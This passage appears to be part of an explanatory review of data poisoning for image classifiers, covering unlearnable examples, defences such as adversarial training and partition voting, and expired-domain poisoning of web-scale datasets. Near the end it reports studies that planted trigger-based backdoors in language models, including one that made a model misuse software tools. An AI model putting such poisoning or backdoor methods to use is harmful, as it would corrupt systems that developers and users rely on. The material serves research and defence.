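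Projection takes little computation and almost completely removes noise shared by a whole class. It is much less effective against noise that varies from image to image, because the linear classifier it relies on has to find the pattern in the poisoned images rather than in the noise alone. It has no effect on autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can't separate by class even when given only the noise.

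Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that networks trained on unlearnable data pick up useful features despite their low accuracy. They took a network trained on error-maximising poison, kept its features, and retrained only its last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 70.0%, compared with 36.0% for a network with random features. This is a concern for an owner who wants to prevent networks from learning anything from the pictures. The method has little value as a defence, since Fowl and colleagues' classifier reached 82% by training on 5,000 clean images alone.

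### Searching for the right distortion

UEraser-Max uses distortions that its designers picked by hand. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to find them automatically. They first train a surrogate on the poisoned images until it relies on the shortcut. A distortion that destroys the shortcut should then raise the surrogate's loss sharply, so they look for a combination T that minimises

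−L(f(T(x)), y) + λ₁‖φ(T(x)) − φ(x)‖² + λ₂‖T(x) − x‖².

Here f is the surrogate and φ extracts features using a network trained on ordinary photographs. The last two terms stop the search from simply ruining the picture. The search covers up to 18 operations, such as shearing, blurring and colour changes. At each stage it blends the results of all the operations using adjustable weights, so it can follow a gradient instead of trying every combination.

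On a ResNet-18, choosing distortions by following the gradient worked better than choosing them at random when the search and the final test used the same kind of poison. With error-minimising noise in both, accuracy reached 80.0%, compared with 77.3% for distortions picked at random from the same 17 operations. Dang and colleagues also applied the distortions found for that noise to five other poisons. They did better than random choice on two and worse on three, including autoregressive poison, where accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 48.0% for random choice.

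Searching for distortions that work against the specific poison can close such a gap. On NTGA, a poison computed using a simplified mathematical model of the victim, accuracy was 55.0% with distortions found for error-minimising noise, 80.3% with random distortions, and 85.9% with distortions found for NTGA itself.

UEraser's three hand-picked operations reached accuracies from 83.9% to 90.2% and did better than the new automatic search on all six poisons tested. Applying the operations in a poor order, however, lowered accuracy on error-minimising noise to 69.2%. For now, a defender who doesn't know the poison has little reason to prefer the automatic search.

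### Why adversarial training helps

In adversarial training, the victim network trains on the worst version of each image within a perturbation bound:

choose θ to minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ, θ), y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

This works against small noise because the original image is among the versions that training considers. If poison changed each pixel by at most 8 levels, the original is within 8 levels of the poisoned image, so training with a bound of 8 includes it. The loss on the original therefore can't exceed the loss on the worst version. With a bound of 4, the search can undo only half of an 8-level change, and the argument no longer applies.

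Zhu and colleagues tested several bounds on poisons limited to 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 training images | Ordinary training | Bound 2/255 | Bound 4/255 | Bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.8% | 85.1% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.2% | 52.8% | 84.3% | 84.6% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 22.9% | 30.6% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues' own noise | 10.0% | 17.4% | 31.8% | 70.6% |
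| ENTF, designed against adversarial training | 92.0% | 81.4% | 78.0% | 75.7% |

A larger bound protects better but lowers accuracy on clean images. Training also takes longer, roughly four times as long if the search for the worst version uses three gradient steps per batch.

Even when the bounds match, accuracy may be poor, because the argument helps only if the network can achieve a low loss on the worst versions. Some newer poisons seem to prevent this. ENTF barely affects ordinary training but lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by 9 to 12 points. On data poisoned with ENTF, a victim who used adversarial training as a precaution would get a less accurate network than one who trained normally.

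*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports that adversarial training on its poisoned images reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5 points below ordinary training on clean images. Some of that gap arises because adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean images, by about nine points in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

The argument also fails when the poison exceeds any bound the victim could reasonably use, as CUDA's blur does. Adversarial training does little against the single altered pixel in the earlier tables because that pixel can change by the full range.

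### Blended images and noisy gradients

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 70% dog and 30% truck is labeled 70% "dog" and 30% "truck". If the dog image is a poison with perturbations of up to 16 levels, blending shrinks them to about 11 at most and mixes them with the truck's pixels. This interferes with a poison whose effect depends on exact pixel values.

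Mixup, which trains a model on blends of images and their labels, does little against most unlearnable data. If dog and truck images each carry their own noise, a blend of 70% dog and 30% truck contains the two noises in the same proportions, so the noise still predicts the blended label. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, models trained with mixup reached at most 31% accuracy for six of the nine poisons.

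DP-SGD is a training method designed for privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the network. For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, it uses

(1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise].

The fraction shortens any gradient longer than C and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose B is 100, C is 1 and a poison has a gradient of length 20. The limit reduces the poison's shift of the average from 0.2 to 0.01, and the added noise helps to hide the remaining shift.

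Limiting the length of gradients works best against a few poisons with very long gradients, such as those with wrong labels. Gradient matching is harder to stop this way because it depends on many correctly labelled images whose gradients point in a similar direction, and shortening a gradient doesn't change its direction. Stronger noise would mask the poison, along with part of what the network should learn.

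### The tests on Guided Diffusion Poisoning

Souri and colleagues tested their attack against seven defences. The victims were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 poisons and a bound of 16/255.

| Defence | Targeted attack: success, clean accuracy | Backdoor: success, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 92.2% | 47.7%, 92.2% |
| Spectral signatures (removes outliers) | 50%, 90.2% | 16.2%, 90.1% |
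| DP-SGD | 50%, 91.3% | 27.7%, 91.5% |
| Mixup | 40%, 91.4% | 24.4%, 91.7% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | not tested | 27.6%, 90.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | not tested | 29.9%, 82.5% |
| STRIP | not tested | 39.2%, 92.0% |
| Neural Cleanse | not tested | 47.7%, 92.2% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for the training images with the lowest loss, on the assumption that a network learns a trigger quickly, and then trains the network to forget them. Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes units that react strongly to small changes in the network's weights. Here it lowered accuracy by nearly ten points and was less effective against the poison than mixup, which lowered accuracy by half a point.

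Neural Cleanse had no effect, probably because it looks for a trigger that works on images of every class, and this trigger was meant for only one. STRIP didn't help much.

Souri and colleagues chose settings that kept accuracy high, and they acknowledge that stricter settings can suppress poisoning much further but reduce accuracy more. The table therefore doesn't show each defence at its strongest. Someone defending a security system might accept losing five points of accuracy to stop more attacks, but the tests don't show how many more that would stop.

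The targeted results are also uncertain. If they come from ten pairs of a target and a wrong class, as the attack's main results do, the success rates of 70% and 40% represent seven successes and four. Even if mixup had no effect, a gap that large would appear in more than a third of such experiments.

The seven defences did not include JPEG compression or purification, although both stopped ordinary gradient matching almost completely in Bhat and colleagues' tests. They might work less well against Guided Diffusion Poisoning. They remove small perturbations, but this attack also builds some of its effect into the generated picture. That picture already resembles a diffusion model's normal output, so a purifier may leave it unchanged.

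### Voting among separately trained models

All these defences have been tested only by experiment, so a new attack may get past them. Splitting the training data gives a guarantee against any attack that uses few enough poisons. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) is one such method.

A defender can divide the training set into separate parts, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every test image. A fixed rule assigns each training image to a part based only on that image's content, so adding a poisoned image doesn't move any others. Each added image therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote per test image.

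Suppose 60 models vote "dog", 39 vote "cat" and one votes "truck", which gives "dog" a lead of 21. At worst, each poison turns one vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat", which cuts the lead by two. Ten poisons could reduce the lead to 1, and "dog" would still win. Eleven could make "cat" the winner. In general, an answer is safe from r inserted poisons if its lead is more than 2r.

An attacker may do more damage by altering an existing image, because the change can move the image to a different part. This affects both the old part and the new one, so it can change two votes. A lead of 21 votes is safe from only five such alterations.

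The guarantee applies to one test image at a time and holds whatever the poisons look like. It also covers backdoors, since the models vote on the image with the trigger in it. But it only ensures that the prediction is the same as it would have been without the poison, and that prediction could still be wrong.

More parts allow larger leads but leave each model with fewer images. Earlier experiments suggest that a model would score about 82% if trained on one of ten parts of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images) and about 75% if trained on one of 20 parts (2,500 images). Even if all 20 models agree, their answer is guaranteed to withstand only nine inserted poisons.

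Guided Diffusion Poisoning uses 50 poisons. If each counts as an insertion, a guarantee would need a lead of 101 votes and so at least 101 models, each trained on about 495 images. For the 500 poisons common in tests of gradient matching, it would need at least 1,001 models with about 50 images each, or five per class. Both figures assume a unanimous vote, but models trained on so few images would rarely agree.

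Voting offers no guarantee for unlearnable data. If an owner has altered 5,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, a guarantee would require more than 10,000 models, each trained on fewer than five images. If the owner has altered all of them, it would require more than 100,000 models, which is more than twice the number of images.

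## How likely are these attacks to work outside the laboratory?

Most experiments so far start with the poison already in the training set, but a real attacker first has to get it there. The attacker also needs labels that suit the attack, a surrogate model similar enough to the victim's, and poison that still works after the victim resizes the images, removes duplicates and mixes in other data.

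### Buying a way in

The organisations that compile the largest image collections often publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that web domains expire. Anyone who buys an expired domain can put a new picture at an address already on the list.

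In 2023, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60 a year. Those domains would have covered about 40,000 images. Older lists were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released. Researchers also bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for six months. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

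The attacker can't edit the captions, but can choose domains whose captions already contain the right word. Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a CLIP model on it. The model gave a target image their chosen label in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter marked a target image as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

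Nobody checks 400 million captions by hand, so an attacker poisoning a dataset of that size doesn't need examples that look correctly labelled. Generated clean-label poison is most useful against datasets whose labels people do check, but these are usually smaller and harder to insert examples into.

### What the maintainers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, and six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Almost any change to the file changes the code, so a user can discard every picture whose hash no longer matches. The researchers also added this check as an option to the most popular download tool. LAION (2024), the organisation behind several of the datasets, reused its 2023 hashes for Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned list of 5.5 billion images and captions.

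Hashes are only a partial solution, and three large datasets published after the warning still lacked them. Checking hashes can also mean discarding a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in an older list, Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website compressing its images again. A looser hash would tolerate such changes, but an attacker could design poison to match it. Hashes also don't help if the poison was already online when the maintainers compiled the list.

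The same routine processing may also weaken poison, since JPEG compression stopped ordinary gradient matching in the purification tests. An attacker who owns the domain controls the exact file it serves but can't prevent the victim from resizing it.

Much less is known about deduplication, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much poison survives it. LAION-5B contains an estimated 700 million duplicate images, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Removing exact copies would stop an attacker who posts one poison many times, but a generator can make every poison different.

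### The same attacks under the same conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced four attacks in roughly their original setups and then changed one condition at a time. The success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used standard augmentation and a more common training method, and to 7% with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

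They then built a benchmark with the same bound, randomly chosen targets and, in most tests, 100 trials per attack. In the pretrained tests, the victim kept a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of them poisoned. The tests that trained a model from scratch used all of CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images. Convex polytope is an older attack related to Bullseye Polytope.

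| Attack | Original setup | Pretrained victim, known to attacker | Pretrained victim, unknown design | Victim trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
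| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

The choice of surrogate model matters most for Bullseye Polytope, which succeeds ten times as often when the attacker has the victim's own feature extractor. An attacker could plausibly have it, because many developers download the same few public networks.

The benchmark tests some attacks under unfavorable conditions. Feature collision and convex polytope rely on fixed features, so the last column tests them outside their intended use. For the label-consistent backdoor, the benchmark used a single-patch trigger instead of the four-corner version that withstands random crops and flips.

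An attack involving a physical object, such as the suitcase in Geiping and colleagues' example, would need to work on whatever image the scanner happened to take. But when Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target photograph left to right, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for convex polytope. They didn't run this test on gradient matching.

### Does the number of poisons matter, or their share?

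Papers on poisoning usually give the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept this share at 1% while enlarging the training set, using each attack's original setup.

| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
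| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

Neither the share of training data that is poisoned nor the number of poisons explains the results alone. If only the share mattered, the results in each row would be roughly equal. If only the number mattered, convex polytope would not have done worse with a hundred times as many poisons.

The evidence is clearer for backdoors in language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. Each of these contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with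 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the behaviour and the setting. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to misuse software tools in response to a trigger. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when 750 made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. They didn't test whether any would survive the safety training that companies normally add.

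There is good reason to doubt that a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. Clean examples do little to counteract a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. But availability poisoning tries to change the answers on ordinary inputs, and every clean example trains the classifier towards the right ones.

In the number-line example, one poison at 13 moved the boundary from 5 to 6.5 when class A had three genuine examples. If class A had 300 examples with the same average, one poison would move the boundary only to 5.02, and moving it to 6.5 would take 100. To move the boundary equally far, the attacker needs the same ratio of poison to clean data, as the gradient-cancelling condition of Lu and colleagues also requires. pGAN scaled even worse, because its damage shrank as the dataset grew even when the share of poison stayed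 the same.

Targeted poisoning probably falls in between, because only clean images similar to the target counteract it. The test with 1,000 poisons in LAION-400M suggests a small share of poisoned images can be enough, but it used only one dataset size.

An attacker can also place only a limited number of poisoned images. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who ran such a site might supply about a tenth of one class. Guided Diffusion Poisoning used about 8% of a class on ImageNet, which is within that limit, though the attacker would also need a suitable diffusion model and the time to run it. Poisoning 3% of all ImageNet images at a tenth of each class would require a site that prominent for about 300 classes.

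### Victims that start from pretrained weights

Nearly all the results on unlearnable data came from networks that started with random parameters. Developers more often start with a pretrained network and adjust it, which is called fine-tuning. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, training every layer in both cases. The network pretrained on ImageNet scored 84.1% after fine-tuning on clean images.

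| Unlearnable data | Accuracy, random start | Accuracy, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising noise | 16.4% | 61.8% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 15.2% | 74.5% |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 10.7% | 82.7% |
| GUE, made by a generator | 13.3% | 23.2% |
| BAIT, the new method | 10.2% | 14.4% |

Most of the older noise lost much of its effect. GUE remained effective here, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.4% accuracy on it. A network that already recognises fur and wheels can lower its loss by using those features, so it needs the noise less. Accuracy fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, which supports this explanation. ResNet-18s trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 usually score about 94%, so Li and colleagues' fine-tuning may have been unusually gentle, changing the network less and giving it less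 chance to learn the noise.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, found that freezing the early layers protects the victim model most. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 13.9% when training started from random weights, 79.3% when the first two of four pretrained blocks were frozen, and 12.4% when the last two were frozen instead. They found that pretrained early layers respond mainly to the coarse structure of natural images, while most of the noise is in finer detail. Freezing these layers prevents them from learning to amplify the noise.

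A data owner can design noise to work against pretrained models. BAIT adds one class's noise to pictures of another class and trains the noise generator so that a pretrained surrogate model predicts the noise's class, which means the noise has to outweigh the picture's own features. The noise still worked after fairly heavy JPEG compression, with the victim model's accuracy at 20.4%. But BAIT gives every image in a class the same noise, and orthogonal projection removes that kind of noise almost completely. The published tests covered only compression and augmentation as defences.

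Wang and colleagues' method makes the noise resemble natural texture to the early layers. When the earliest layers were frozen, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 33.0% with this method and 46.9–66.8% with seven others. They also fitted ordinary noise to one set of pretrained weights. Accuracy was 28% when the victim used those weights and at least 45% when it used others.

### What an attacker needs and what an owner needs

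Pretraining can help an attacker with a single target, because feature collision and Bullseye Polytope exploit fixed, publicly available features. But pretraining mostly hinders an owner who wants to make photographs useless for training.

An attacker has to break into a dataset or slip images into it, while an owner only has to publish the altered pictures. But the owner needs noise on nearly all the available pictures, and it has to work against everyone who copies them, now or later, whereas an attacker may need only one success against one classifier and can wait for a good opportunity. Methods such as BAIT also require the owner to guess which classes the trainer will use.

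A screen that finds and removes poisoned data defeats an attacker, but it gives owners who poisoned their own photographs what they wanted, because nobody trains on the removed photographs.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish laboratory results from tests on outside systems, such as commercial services, and from sustained use. They found little evidence beyond controlled benchmarks for the protective methods they surveyed.

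### Has anyone done it?

Attacks on classifiers with generated poison appear to be known only from experiments. The 28 organisations in a survey cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues worried more about data poisoning than about other attacks on machine learning. But in *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the expired-domain research, Carlini (2023) said there were almost no "real" attacks despite about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning.

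Carlini and colleagues checked whether someone had already used expired domains to poison these datasets by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, although about 183 million of its images had changed in some way by August 2022. The search covered one method of attack on two datasets, and it couldn't reveal poisoning of private data or of systems such as spam filters and malware detectors. A successful targeted attack might also go unnoticed.

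The closest real case is a protest by artists on the website ArtStation, which *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released, the artists uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to taint the data for future models. They did not use a generator to make the pictures, and they were not targeting a classifier. They were owners protesting openly, and anyone who looked at the pictures could see what they had done.
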